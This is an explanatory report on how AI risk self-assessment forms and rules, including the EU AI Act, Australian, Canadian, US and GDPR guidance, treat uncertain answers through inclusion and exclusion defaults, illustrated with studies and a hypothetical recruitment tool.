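# Conservative Defaults for Uncertain Answers in AI Risk Self-Assessment

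## What is an AI risk self-assessment, and where does uncertainty enter it?

An AI risk self-assessment is a structured set of questions that an organisation uses to judge how much harm one of its AI systems could do, and which safety duties therefore apply. The organisation may have built the system or may only use it. It makes the judgement itself, and an outside body sees the result later, if at all. Such assessments are part of risk-based regulation, such as the European Union's AI Act (in force since August 2024), which imposes stricter duties on more dangerous systems. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) point out in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that obligations under the Act increase with the assessed risk, so the companies doing the assessing have a reason to prefer a low risk rating.

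In this report, the assessor is the person or team who fills in the form. An obligation is a safety duty that the assessment can trigger, such as testing, documentation, human oversight or outside review. A finding is a recorded conclusion that a risk is present or an obligation applies. The assessor gives an unsure answer when they do not know or leave the space blank.

The Australian Government's form has a common layout. The Digital Transformation Agency, which issues the government's policy on AI use, requires two named people for each assessment: an assessing officer who completes it and an approving officer who signs it off. The assessing officer can be a risk specialist or a project officer from the business area that wants the system. The assessment starts while the team is still designing the project. The team first rates the inherent risks, meaning the risks before it adds any new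 safeguards. If every rating is low, the approving officer can end the process there. If any rating is medium or high, the team completes eight more sections, on fairness, testing, privacy and other matters, unless it narrows the project until all the ratings are low or drops it. Agencies have until 15 December 2026 to apply this process to every use that the policy covers.

Other self-assessments differ in when they happen and who does them. The Australian Government's *AI screening questions*, a separate form for organisations in general, has seven questions to answer before anyone writes a business case or commits money. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) assigns the assessment to a mixed team of engineers, lawyers, security staff and people who know the business. The team repeats it from the first idea until the system is retired.

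### One tool, four kinds of not knowing

A hypothetical British county council receives 9,000 job applications a year and wants to buy a tool that scores each one from 0 to 100 and sorts it into one of three piles: interview, reserve and reject. A recruiter would look through the reject pile on Friday afternoons. The council's self-assessment form, a composite of published ones, starts with scope questions, followed by risk ratings, evidence questions and a final classification. If the council classifies the tool as higher-risk, an outside body must test it for bias before anyone uses it.

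Scope questions determine which rules apply. *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026) describes a web form for the EU Act, tested with 78 practitioners at a large industrial company. The form first asks about geography, exemptions and whether the product is an AI system, then lists prohibited and high-risk uses. Participants often got stuck on the definition of "AI system". The council can answer that question easily because the supplier advertises the product as AI, but it is unsure whether the tool decides without human involvement. *Recruitment rewired*, a report from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), defines automated decision-making as decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on people. An employer that makes such decisions needs a lawful basis and must be meaningfully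 transparent with candidates, according to DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026). Human involvement takes an employer out of this category only if it is meaningful, so the council has to judge whether a Friday skim of the rejected applications qualifies.

The council knows every relevant fact here, including how many minutes the recruiter spends, but not exactly what "meaningful" covers. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) distinguishes ambiguous terms from vague ones. An ambiguous term has several distinct meanings, and the reader must pick one. A vague term, such as "tall", has a single meaning with unclear limits, so the reader must decide whether it applies to a given case. "Meaningful" is mostly vague. A lawyer can narrow the doubt, but there may be no right answer until a regulator or a court rules on a similar case.

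A rule for uncertain answers does not help when an assessor is confident but wrong. Browne Jacobson's *Algorithms in the hiring room* summarises evidence that the regulator gathered from over 30 employers. Most believed that their tools only supported human decisions, but the evidence pointed to solely automated decisions. The employers took part voluntarily and the regulator did not audit them, so they may not represent employers in general.

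The team then rates the risks. Under the UK toolkit, it scores each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and from 1 to 5 for impact, and multiplies the two. The council can do this for the use it has in mind. But in two years a new head of personnel might use the system to score existing staff and choose whom to make redundant. The council cannot look up whether that will happen, because nobody has decided it yet. *Dark Speculation* (2025) concerns the most advanced AI systems, but its distinction between two kinds of uncertainty also applies here. Under Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, people can list the possible events but cannot attach probabilities to them. Under "radical uncertainty", they cannot even complete the list. The redundancy scheme is an example of Knightian uncertainty, because someone has thought of it. Uses that nobody has imagined fall under radical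 uncertainty, and the team cannot score them however carefully it fills in the form.

It is unclear how far beyond a system's intended use an assessor should look. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025) bases the rating on the system's intended scope and function, but also has assessors consider misuse and departures from the expected use. Several participants in Schnitzer and colleagues' study misclassified their systems because they answered the questions on prohibited practices with hypothetical misuse in mind, although the questions concerned intended use.

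The evidence questions cover what the council can show. Under the Australian guidance, agencies that buy a model are to determine how the supplier evaluated it, including the test data and benchmarks used, and review what the supplier did to reduce unwanted bias. The guidance's example of unfairness is a screening tool for job applicants, which may reproduce past discrimination if it learns from discriminatory hiring. The council's supplier replies that its testing was rigorous but declines to name the groups of applicants it tested on. Unlike the other doubts, this one concerns something the supplier already knows. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) lists such information asymmetry, along with the shortage of historical data, among the causes of incomplete knowledge about AI. The council can press for the test report or make it a condition of the contract.

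In the Australian tool, the detailed evidence questions come after the first ratings, and a team that rated everything low never reaches them. An optimistic guess early on can therefore lead the team to skip the questions that might have corrected it.

The council's two assessors disagree on the last step, the final classification. Both think the tool will misread some CVs with unusual layouts, and both call the consequence minor because those applicants can apply again. The personnel officer considers that consequence "unlikely", while the equality adviser considers it "possible". In the risk matrix of the Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk assessment for use of AI*, a minor consequence is low risk if it is unlikely and medium risk if it is possible. The UK toolkit puts the boundary between those two words at 20%, so the assessors could choose different words even if their estimates were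 as close as 18% and 22%.

That small gap can decide the overall rating, because under the Australian guidance the overall rating is the highest rating in any of the eight categories. If, for illustration, each category had an independent one-in-ten chance of a borderline dispute that a cautious reader would settle by choosing the higher rating, the chance of at least one such dispute would be 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%.

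More facts will not always end a disagreement, because a vague term can lead two people to different answers even when each feels certain. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four raters read the same requirements of the EU Act and judged which of them concerned risks specific to AI. At least one rater said yes for 44 requirements, and a vote weighted by the raters' confidence kept 27. The raters were classifying legal text rather than assessing a live system.

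### Why every form has a default

The council still needs a classification. Suppose its assessors have scored the impact of unfair rejection at 4 and left the likelihood blank. An ordinary spreadsheet that multiplies the two treats the empty cell as zero and returns 0, which is below the lowest score a real risk can get. Filling the blank with 1 gives 4, the middle value of 3 gives 12, and the maximum of 5 gives 20, so none of these options is neutral. If the spreadsheet returns an error instead, someone must decide whether the project waits or goes ahead, and that decision affects the outcome just as a number would.

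Toxicologists met this problem decades ago. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has to estimate the dangers of chemicals it knows little about. The National Academy of Sciences' *Science and Decisions* observed that nobody can finish a risk assessment without making an assumption, stated or unstated, wherever knowledge is missing. An unstated assumption of this kind is called a "missing default". The report's main example was chemicals without adequate studies in humans or animals. With few exceptions, the EPA treated them as though they posed no cancer risk worth regulating, and it did no cancer assessment that could have shown otherwise.

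AI forms can also lack a default for uncertain answers. In the form that Schnitzer and colleagues built, users answer each classification question with yes or no, or choose from a list that includes "none of the above" but not "don't know". If a user can't tell whether a system belongs on the list of high-risk uses and chooses "none of the above", the obligations are left out, whereas the same choice on the list of exemptions keeps them in. Participants liked having a free-text box to explain their doubts, but what they wrote there didn't affect the classification.

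An inclusion default keeps an obligation in place until someone shows that it does not apply, while an exclusion default leaves it out until someone shows that it does. If the council's supplier never sends the test report, the council pays for the outside bias test under an inclusion default, but starts sorting applications without that test under an exclusion default.

Either rule can lead to an error. If the council would have found with full knowledge that the tool was not higher-risk, the test is an unneeded obligation, meaning one that a rule imposes although it does not apply. If the council would have found that the tool was higher-risk, skipping the test is a missed obligation, meaning one that a rule leaves out although it does apply. When an answer stays unsure, an inclusion default can produce only unneeded obligations and an exclusion default only missed ones, so choosing a default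 means choosing which error to risk. The EPA committee made the same point about chemicals, that any set of defaults contains a value judgment about overestimating and underestimating risk, even one designed to balance the two exactly.

How long a default lasts also depends on the source of the doubt. If the doubt is about the missing test report, an inclusion default may last a fortnight, and it gives the council a reason to chase the supplier. If the doubt is about future uses, the default could last forever, because nobody can show that a tool will never serve another purpose. The council then needs another way to end it, such as restricting the tool to new applicants and reassessing it if that changes. If the doubt is about the word "meaningful", the default lasts until someone with authority decides what counts.

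### Three meanings of "default"

So far, "default" has meant a written or unwritten rule about what counts as the answer when the facts are unknown. Written defaults are the oldest kind in risk assessment. The National Academies' *Strategies for Improving Risk Assessment*, part of a 1994 review of the EPA's methods, describes "default options" as guidelines that the agency follows unless adequate evidence supports a departure. This puts the burden of persuasion on whoever wants to depart from them. The EPA still uses defaults. According to AIHA's *Technical Guidance Summarizes Default Values in EPA Risk Assessments* (2025), the agency may use set values when it does not know, for instance, what containers a company will use to transport a new chemical. If the council worked under such a rule, its personnel officer could drop the bias test only if someone produced adequate evidence for doing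 so and someone else accepted it.

In software design, a default is an answer that is already on the screen when the assessor arrives. The business software company ServiceNow sells a tool for AI impact assessments, and its *Perform impact assessment on an AI use case* (2026) explains that answers given when staff first register a system carry forward into the matching assessment questions. If a manager registered the council's tool as "decision support", the assessor might find that answer already in place. A preselected answer can point towards caution or away from it. It influences the assessor through haste, habit or the sense that somebody has already thought about the matter. An assessor who can overwrite it freely has no burden of persuasion to meet.

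"Cautious default" can also mean an instruction to err on the side of caution. Under the Australian guidance, for example, assessors should chothe higher rating where there is uncertainty or disagreement, which would settle the dispute over the misread CVs as medium. But the instruction has no effect unless the personnel officer notices a doubt, admits it, and records a rating that brings more work. The officer may feel sure that "unlikely" is right and see no reason to apply the instruction, or may claim to feel sure in order to avoid the bias test.

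Evidence about one of these may not apply to the others. An experiment in which people leave a pre-ticked box unchanged is relevant to an assessor who finds "decision support" already filled in. It does not measure how often an assessor will admit to doubt when told to be careful, or how much proof a reviewer will demand before waiving the council's bias test.

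## How often are assessors unsure, and which way do they err?

No one seems to have published a count of how often people are unsure when they fill in real AI risk assessments. The closest figures come from tests of classification tools, one government trial, and studies that sorted AI systems under the EU's rules.

### How many systems are hard to classify?

The best-known figure comes from *AI Act* (2023) by appliedAI, a Munich organisation that promotes AI in European industry. appliedAI tried to classify 106 AI systems from a public library of business examples and could not tell whether 42 of them (40%) were high-risk. It judged 44 low-risk (42%), 19 high-risk (18%) and one possibly prohibited. The 40% figure is now mainly of historical interest because the study applied drafts of the EU Act, not the final text.

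An exclusion default for the doubtful cases would have left 19 systems (18% of the sample) in the high-risk class, while an inclusion default would have put 61 (58%) there. The European Commission had expected between 5% and 15% of AI applications to be high-risk. The effect also varied widely between business functions, as these counts from appliedAI's results show.

| Business function | Systems | High-risk under an exclusion default | High-risk under an inclusion default |
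|---|---|---|---|
| Human resources | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Accounting and finance | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Customer service | 14 | 4 | 8 |
| IT and security | 11 | 2 | 8 |
| Legal | 10 | 1 | 6 |
| Logistics and supply chain | 11 | 0 | 6 |
| Research and development | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Production | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Purchasing | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Marketing and sales | 14 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 106 | 19 | 61 |

The default hardly matters in human resources, the category that includes the council's recruitment tool, because the draft explicitly named recruitment. In accounting and finance, it determines the result in seven out of ten cases.

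Most of the doubt was about what the draft's wording meant. Thirty of the 42 unclear systems might have fallen under the draft's list of sensitive uses, and 12 under its link to existing product-safety laws. Law enforcement alone accounted for 13. For example, the draft covered systems used "on behalf of" law enforcement authorities, and appliedAI could not tell whether that included software banks use to meet their legal duty to look for money laundering. In another unclear case, General Motors had used AI to design a bracket that anchors a seat belt. The bracket matters for safety, but the AI that designed it is not part of the car.

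Some of the doubts were slight. The draft covered systems that "allocate tasks" to people according to their behaviour or traits. The food brand Maggi has a chatbot that suggests recipes to suit the user and explains how to peel a pineapple, and appliedAI listed it as unclear because the draft's wording did not clearly exclude it. An inclusion default applied to every "unclear" system would have treated this chatbot like the money-laundering software.

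The 40% figure is a poor estimate of how often an assessor inside a company would be unsure. The appliedAI Institute for Europe worked from short public descriptions and acknowledges in its *Risk Classification Database* that missing details contributed to the unclear results. Someone who runs the system would know many of those details. But appliedAI had lawyers review its work, which a hurried project officer may not do. The sample was also not representative of AI in European companies.

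Assessors were still unsure about some systems under the final Act. *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, from the appliedAI Institute for Europe, used five language models and then human reviewers to classify 628 German AI startups from their public materials. It could not classify 69 of them (11%). One startup's software for predicting battery behavior could be high-risk if it performs a safety function in critical infrastructure and low-risk elsewhere. About a quarter of the 559 startups it did classify were high-risk.

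The drop from 40% to 11% doesn't show that the law became clearer. The later study counted companies and gave each one the class of its riskiest product, so one clearly high-risk product would be enough to classify a company even if its other products were doubtful. It also left out the Act's exemption for listed uses that pose no significant risk, because there was no official guidance on it yet. A real assessor has to decide whether that exemption applies. The Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk classification on 19 May 2026, after the study was finished.

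Neither study observed what companies do with a doubtful system. appliedAI assumed they would choose the high-risk class to be safe, citing feedback from companies and a general aversion to risk. Its talks with European institutions pointed instead towards treating most of the unclear cases as lower-risk. Vendors reported that customers were very reluctant to use AI at all if it might be high-risk.

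### What practitioners do when a question is hard

Schnitzer and colleagues came closer to real self-assessment. They watched 11 practitioners apply their web form to real systems, and 67 others used it alone. Of those 67, 21 (31%) said they had difficulty with particular questions. Nine people named the same one, which asks whether another EU law already requires an outside body to check the product. Answering it requires knowing the scope and procedures of 20 product laws, far more than most engineers or managers can be expected to know.

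The form included contact details for an expert. Only six of the 67 users opened them, so at least 15 of the 21 who reported difficulty did not. Yet in the questionnaire afterwards, users gave the availability of an expert the highest typical rating of any kind of help. The researchers' explanation is that an expert is very useful to those who need one and irrelevant to everyone else. Alternatively, people may like having an expert available but not want to spend time asking. We can't tell from the click data, since some users may have solved the problem by asking a colleague or by using the form's definitions and examples, which users opened far more often.

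Schnitzer and colleagues warn that users who were still in doubt may have chosen a wrong answer because there was no "unsure" option. Their data do not show how many did.

The 31% could be too high or too low as a measure of doubt. Some assessors who struggled with a question may have resolved their doubt after reading an example, while others may have misread a question without noticing and reported no difficulty. For instance, an engineer who has worked with the EU's machinery law for years could confidently apply its definition of "safety component", which differs from the one in the EU Act.

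### Errors in both directions

Some of the errors in these studies were towards strictness, even though a lower rating means less work for the self-assessor. The participants who answered the questions on prohibited practices with hypothetical misuse in mind were pushing their own systems towards the strictest class in the Act.

The only study here that scored people against known answers was small. Hanif, Constantino Torres and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach*, asked 16 people working in AI-related fields, seven of them with a legal background, to classify short descriptions of AI systems under the draft Act. Each person classified four systems from the legal text alone, then four more with a decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no questions leading to a risk class. Half of the eight systems were obvious cases that the draft itself addressed,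 and the researchers measured accuracy only on those.

Participants got 65.6% of the obvious cases right without the tree and 71.9% with it. Eight people read each obvious case in each condition, so that is 21 and 23 correct answers out of 32. The two-answer difference is weak evidence that the tree helped, especially since everyone used it second, after some practice. Even with the tree, people who worked in the field got more than a quarter of the obvious cases wrong.

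They also disagreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. With the tree, it rose from 0.32 to 0.44 on the obvious cases but fell from 0.23 to 0.09 on the harder ones. Values below 0.67 are usually considered too low even for tentative conclusions.

The disagreements went in both directions. The researchers counted a system that recognises patients' emotions as high-risk, but nearly half of those who used the tree called it limited-risk because they thought a system meant to help patients would not seriously harm anyone's rights. In a real assessment, they would have missed an obligation. Another system estimated how likely offenders were to reoffend. The literature treats it as high-risk, but some participants called it prohibited because they saw offenders as a vulnerable group. Several participants with a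 background in ethics tended to call every system prohibited.

Hanif and colleagues did not publish how many errors were too strict and how many were too lenient. Their participants also spent only a minute or two on each case and had nothing to lose by answering strictly, since no budget or launch date depended on the result.

Language models can also err mostly in one direction. In the German startup study, the automated tool agreed with the final human classification for 501 of 559 startups (89.6%). In 57 of the 58 disagreements, the tool chose a stricter class than the reviewers did. These included 49 startups that it classified as high-risk and they classified as low-risk. This happened even though the tool's designers had set it to choose the lower class whenever the models' votes tied, a rule they described as conservative. But the reviewers saw the tool's answer before giving their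 own, so the count would leave out any errors where they too readily accepted a lenient answer.

### Why so few high ratings in Australia?

The best evidence from real organisations comes from a trial of an earlier version of the Australian Government's form. Between September and November 2024, 21 agencies volunteered to test it. According to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Context, data and rationale*, they reported 43 assessments. In 22 of these, every risk was low and the assessment ended after the first three sections. Another 14 continued past those sections, and the agencies did not say whether the other seven did. Only two of the 43 had a high-risk rating.

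None of the 14 longer assessments was finished or got through legal review by the end of the trial, and only a handful went before an agency's internal governance body. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Findings and recommendations* explains that legal teams usually needed at least several weeks, and longer for complicated matters. They also wanted a clearer idea of what they were approving. Some agencies would have had to pay for outside legal advice.

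In 23 survey responses from 16 agencies, 17% said that filling in the document took less than a day and 70% said one to five days. One assessment took more than 20 working days and involved over 20 officials. For the whole process, 22% of responses reported 11 to 20 days, but about half gave no duration, so these times are less certain.

So every assessment known to have finished during the trial had rated all its risks low. An officer who wanted to finish an assessment by November had a reason to prefer low ratings, but the published findings don't show that anyone acted on it.

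The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) gives several reasons for the small number of high-risk and completed cases. The trial lasted only three months, while AI projects often take much longer to develop and approve. Taking part was voluntary, and agencies gave priority to more urgent work. Few agencies had AI systems in use, and most brought simple, early-stage projects that did not involve sensitive data. The DTA also suggests that some officers knew too little about the risks of AI and gave low risk ratings to uses that should have gone on to the longer assessment.

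The innocent explanations could account for most of the pattern. If agencies tried out a new form on their easiest projects, we would expect about 22 low ratings. The last explanation is still worth taking seriously, because people named the risk rating as a particularly challenging part of the form in 43% of the survey responses. Participants also told the Digital Transformation Agency that officers "don't know what they don't know", and officers who have never heard of a risk will not rate it high. The trial version, unlike the current form, also asked officers to rate each risk after allowing for planned safeguards, so officers who were too optimistic about a safeguard could rate a medium risk as low.

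In 65% of the survey responses, people said the form had helped them find risks that their existing procedures would have missed. But the trial examined how the process worked, not whether the ratings were correct, so the published figures would be the same whether all 22 low ratings were right or ten of them were wrong.

### The missing error rate

None of these studies measures how often real self-assessments miss obligations. That would require a set of systems to which an obligation applied and a count of how many of their assessors left it out. Hanif and colleagues had correct answers, but only for one-sentence descriptions of other people's systems. Schnitzer and colleagues had practitioners and real systems, but reported no independent classification to compare with the users' results. In the appliedAI studies, outsiders classified the systems, so there was no self-assessment to check.

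Even a reliable error rate would not show how many errors a cautious default could prevent, because the default would not change the answers of assessors who made errors but felt sure. Hanif and colleagues did not report how confident participants were when they classified the emotion-recognition system as limited-risk.

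## What do current laws and tools do with an unsure answer?

When an answer is unsure, some rules include the case by default and others exclude it. Some forms make assessors pick an answer even if they are in doubt, as Schnitzer and colleagues' web form did. Another approach is to refer the question to a regulator or a senior official. Many rules combine these approaches, and the EU's AI Act has opposite defaults for two questions that a company answers in sequence.

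### How a company classifies its own system in the EU

Under the Act, the "provider" classifies the AI system. The provider is the organisation that develops the system, or has someone else develop it, and supplies it under its own name. Article 6 sets out two ways a system can be classed as high-risk (current wording in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a consolidated text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). The first covers AI that is a product, or a safety component of one, if EU product law requires an outside body to check that product. The second covers uses listed in Annex III, which spans eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement.

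Suppose the supplier of the council's recruitment tool also sells it in the EU. The supplier has to compare the tool's intended purpose with the list. The intended purpose is the use the supplier describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Selecting job applicants is on the list, so the tool is high-risk unless an exemption applies.

Article 6(3) exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. A system has to meet at least one of four conditions, which the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) illustrates with examples:

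- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, for instance by flagging contradictions in it.
- It detects patterns in past human decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence those decisions without proper human review. An example is a quality check on officials' past decisions about who was eligible for a service.
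- It prepares for an assessment, for instance by showing an official which laws are relevant to a benefits claim.

The council's tool meets none of these conditions. In the Commission's view, scoring or ranking the data a system receives is more than a narrow procedural task, and evaluating a specific case is more than preparatory work. The tool also profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate things such as their ability to do a job, and a listed system that profiles people can never use the exemption. The supplier could not gain the exemption by splitting the tool into a harmless CV reader and a separate ranking module, because the Commission would treat the two as one system if their joint output influenced the decision.

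Under the draft, the recruiter's Friday skim of the reject pile would not take the tool off the list, because human involvement has no effect on whether a use is listed. Adding a human reviewer is also not enough to earn a provider the exemption. The council struggled to decide whether the recruiter's involvement was "meaningful" under British data protection law, but the supplier would not need to answer that question to classify the tool in the EU.

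The Act treats listed uses as high-risk by default. The Commission allows the exemption only if the provider can demonstrate that a condition applies, and it reads the conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. A provider who is unsure whether its system qualifies for the exemption should therefore treat it as high-risk.

Under the draft, providers do not have to make a separate, difficult judgement about whether the risk is "significant", because meeting one of the conditions is enough. They must still interpret the conditions in light of whether the system materially influences decisions, which can also be hard to judge.

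The Commission may add to the four conditions if there is "concrete and reliable evidence" of listed systems that pose no significant risk. It must delete a condition if there is such evidence that the deletion is necessary to maintain the level of protection. Until there is such evidence, the existing conditions stand, much as the EPA's default options do.

### Doubts about the list itself

The Act's rules are less cautious when a provider can't tell whether a use is on the list, because nothing in Article 6 puts a doubtful use there. Article 6(4) requires a written assessment from a provider who considers that a system "referred to in Annex III" is not high-risk, so it doesn't require one from a provider who decides that its system was never on the list.

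Two companies with similar products and similar doubts could therefore leave very different records. One claims the exemption, writes down its reasons and registers the system, while the other decides that the list doesn't cover its product and neither documents nor registers it. National authorities supervise both decisions, but they would have to discover the second product without a register. A company that wants to avoid paperwork has a reason to decide that the list doesn't cover its product.

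Doubts of this kind may be common. They accounted for most of the systems that appliedAI found unclear, although appliedAI worked from drafts with a different list.

The European Commission has tried to settle some of these doubts, including appliedAI's question about money-laundering software. It gives the example of an accounting firm that uses AI to detect money laundering because the law requires the firm to do so. The firm acts on its own behalf, so the system is not high-risk under the law enforcement heading. A default only decides what happens while a doubt lasts, but an answer like this removes the doubt for every company in the same position.

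EU lawmakers took a similar approach to safety components. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, explains that the old definition was too unclear for providers and risked classifying too many systems as high-risk. The new definition excludes AI used solely for purposes such as convenience or efficiency, with no bearing on safety, but includes AI whose failure would endanger health and safety.

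This leaves room for doubt about how a system could fail. Secure Privacy (2026), a company that sells compliance software, describes an example from the draft guidelines, which predate the amendment. A system that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently is high-risk even if the maker sells it as an efficiency feature, because a failure could cause a fire, an explosion or a carbon monoxide leak. An engineer who does not know whether a fault could do this would be as unsure under the new definition as under the old one.

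The European Commission's draft is stricter about products with many possible uses. Under its general part, if a provider presents a system as useful for all sorts of purposes and does not consistently exclude high-risk ones, the system counts as intended for high-risk uses too, particularly if those uses are feasible and foreseeable. A company that advertises an AI assistant "for every department" could therefore have a high-risk recruitment system, even if it never mentioned recruitment. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the company's examples or advertising promote the excluded use.

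This rule works even if the provider never admits doubt, because an authority can read the advertising. The provider can avoid the high-risk class by describing the limits on use clearly and consistently in all its materials.

### Does doubt mean high-risk?

Secure Privacy claims that the draft guidelines classify a system as high-risk whenever its classification is genuinely in doubt. Such a rule would be an inclusion default for all of Article 6, but neither the general principles nor the chapter on the exemption contains it.

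In its general principles, the European Commission instead suggests that providers in doubt can put questions to the AI Act service desk, which the Commission runs, and to the national authorities that supervise the market. The provider remains responsible for the classification. The passage sets no deadline for a reply and no rule for classifying the system in the meantime. A provider could ask, get no reply before its launch date, and go ahead on the assumption that its system is not high-risk.

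The narrow reading of the exemption is closest to Secure Privacy's rule. It applies when a provider is unsure whether a listed system qualifies for the exemption, but not when the provider is unsure whether the system is listed.

The draft guidelines could still change. Secure Privacy reported in late July 2026 that the consultation had closed on 23 July and that the Commission expected to adopt the final version by the end of the year. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

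### The fight over the register

A provider who claims the exemption must document its assessment before putting the system on the market or into service. According to the European Commission, the document should describe the system's intended purpose, why the system falls under the list, which condition exempts it and why, and why it does not profile people. The provider must give the document to authorities on request. Nobody has to approve the exemption in advance, but authorities can later reclassify the system and fine a provider who misclassified it to get around the rules.

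The original Act also required the provider to register the exempted system in an EU database. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (November 2025) would have removed this requirement but kept the written assessment. The Commission argued that registration was a disproportionate burden because exempted systems pose no significant risk. It estimated that its full package of changes to the Act would save between €297 million and €433 million.

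The Commission's argument depends on providers having classified their systems correctly. Registration is useful partly because they might have made mistakes. Without registration, an authority could still ask for a provider's assessment, but it would first have to learn of the system some other way. The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor advised against the change. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, they argued that it would undermine accountability and public trust.

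The European Parliament and Council kept the register in the regulation they adopted in July 2026, calling registration of exempted systems "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". In their entries, providers must still name the condition they rely on for the exemption, but they no longer have to summarise their grounds for it or list the EU countries where they offer the system.

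The reasons will therefore be in the provider's own file. The Commission encourages organisations that buy AI to check the database. A buyer could learn there that a supplier considers its tool a "preparatory task", but would have to ask the supplier why.

The same regulation delayed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for uses on the Annex III list and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The duty to write an assessment under Article 6(4) is also delayed, so there are no records yet from which to count how often providers claim the exemption or how often they are wrong. Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply do not have to comply unless their design changes significantly, but high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

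### Australia's higher rating

The *Inherent risk assessment* part of the Australian Government's guidance has a simpler instruction, which is to choose the higher rating when there is uncertainty or disagreement. Under this guidance, seven low ratings can't offset one medium rating.

Disagreement is a useful trigger because other people can see it. An assessor can keep a doubt private, but it is harder to hide that the equality adviser wrote "possible" where the personnel officer wrote "unlikely". The instruction works best if two people rate the risk separately before they discuss it. If one person fills in the form, or the team agrees on a rating before anyone writes one down, there may be no disagreement to record.

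The guidance also tells assessors to explain each rating and document the main assumptions and evidence behind it. An approving officer can then see that a low rating depends on, say, the supplier's promise that it tested the tool for bias. Assessors are to consider the expected benefits before deciding whether to go ahead with a project that has significant but manageable risks, so they have no reason to lower a risk rating because the project is valuable.

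The Australian default creates less work than the EU one. A medium rating only requires the team to fill in more of the form, which wastes some days if the team was too cautious. A provider in the EU that can't show it qualifies for the exemption has to meet the full set of high-risk requirements. But no outside body checks whether the Australian team applied the instruction.

### When in doubt, do the assessment

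Under Europe's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment before it uses personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk. Guidelines issued in 2017 by the Article 29 Working Party, a group of European data protection regulators, similarly recommend doing an assessment when it is unclear whether one is necessary.

The guidelines also list nine warning signs, such as scoring people, using data about vulnerable people and applying new technology. In most cases, two signs are enough to require an assessment. The council's tool scores people and applies new technology, so the council should do one. An organisation that sees the signs but decides against an assessment should record its reasons and include the views of its data protection officer.

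This is a recommendation rather than a legal presumption, but it suits doubts that an assessor can resolve by investigating. If the obligation turns out to be unneeded, the organisation will have carried out an investigation that may show whether anything else is necessary. If the assessment finds a high risk that the organisation cannot reduce, a referral replaces the inclusion default, because the law requires the organisation to consult the regulator before it starts.

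### Canada's points

Canadian federal departments use a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they automate administrative decisions. Answers are worth points, and the total, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the system's impact level. Level I is up to 25%, Level II up to 50%, Level III up to 75% and Level IV up to 100%. Departments publish the results.

In a system like this, the default depends on how the form scores each answer. Suppose a project scores 52% of the available points and is therefore in Level III, and four of those percentage points come from a question the assessor is unsure about. If the assessor answers "no", the project drops to 48%, which puts it in Level II. A human must make the final decision at Level III but not at Level II, so one doubtful answer could remove that safeguard.

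The questionnaire also gives points for measures that reduce risk, and a project with at least 80% of those points gets a 15% reduction in its impact score. An assessor who is unsure whether a safeguard exists and answers "no" earns no points for it, and the project may lose the reduction. A cautious-sounding "no" can therefore raise the impact level in this part of the form and lower it in another.

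Canada's method of adding up points also gives each doubtful answer less weight than Australia's method does. A doubtful answer changes the Canadian level only if the total is close to a boundary, whereas one doubtful category can set the overall Australian rating by itself.

### The US presumption

In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget issued memo M-25-21, which sets rules for federal agencies' use of AI. The memo defines AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions with legal, material, binding or significant effects on people's rights or safety. It also lists purposes for which agencies must presume that AI is high-impact. Agencies that use high-impact AI must follow minimum practices, including testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring and human oversight.

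The presumption resembles the EU's treatment of listed uses. An agency can conclude that a particular use does not meet the definition, but it has to put that in writing for its chief AI officer. If it can't decide, the use remains high-impact. But as in the EU, the presumption helps only if the agency recognises that the use is on the list.

The memo also allows waivers, which let an agency accept that its system is high-impact but not follow one or more of the minimum practices. The chief AI officer can grant a waiver if following the practice would increase overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical agency operations. The agency must report waivers to OMB. The number of waivers doesn't show how often agencies overcame the presumption, which would require a count of the uses they removed from the high-impact class.

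The rules differ as much in the records they leave as in their defaults:

| Rule | What happens to an unsure answer | Who may depart from it | What record remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Act: is the use on the list? | The obligations stay out unless the provider finds that the use is listed | The provider decides, under the authorities' supervision | None under Article 6(4) if the provider decides that the use is not listed |
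| EU Act: is a listed use exempt? | The obligations stay | The provider, if it can show that a condition applies and the system does not profile people | A written assessment and a database entry that names the condition |
| EU draft guidelines: broadly marketed systems | The system counts as high-risk | The provider, by excluding high-risk uses consistently | The provider's instructions, contracts and advertising |
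| EU draft guidelines: other doubtful cases | The provider can ask the service desk or an authority | The provider still decides | The draft's advice on doubtful cases requires none |
| Australian Government guidance | The higher rating applies | The assessing team, subject to the approving officer's sign-off | An explanation of each rating and the main assumptions |
| European data protection guidelines | The organisation does an impact assessment | The organisation | Its reasons for not doing one, with the data protection officer's views, if there were warning signs |
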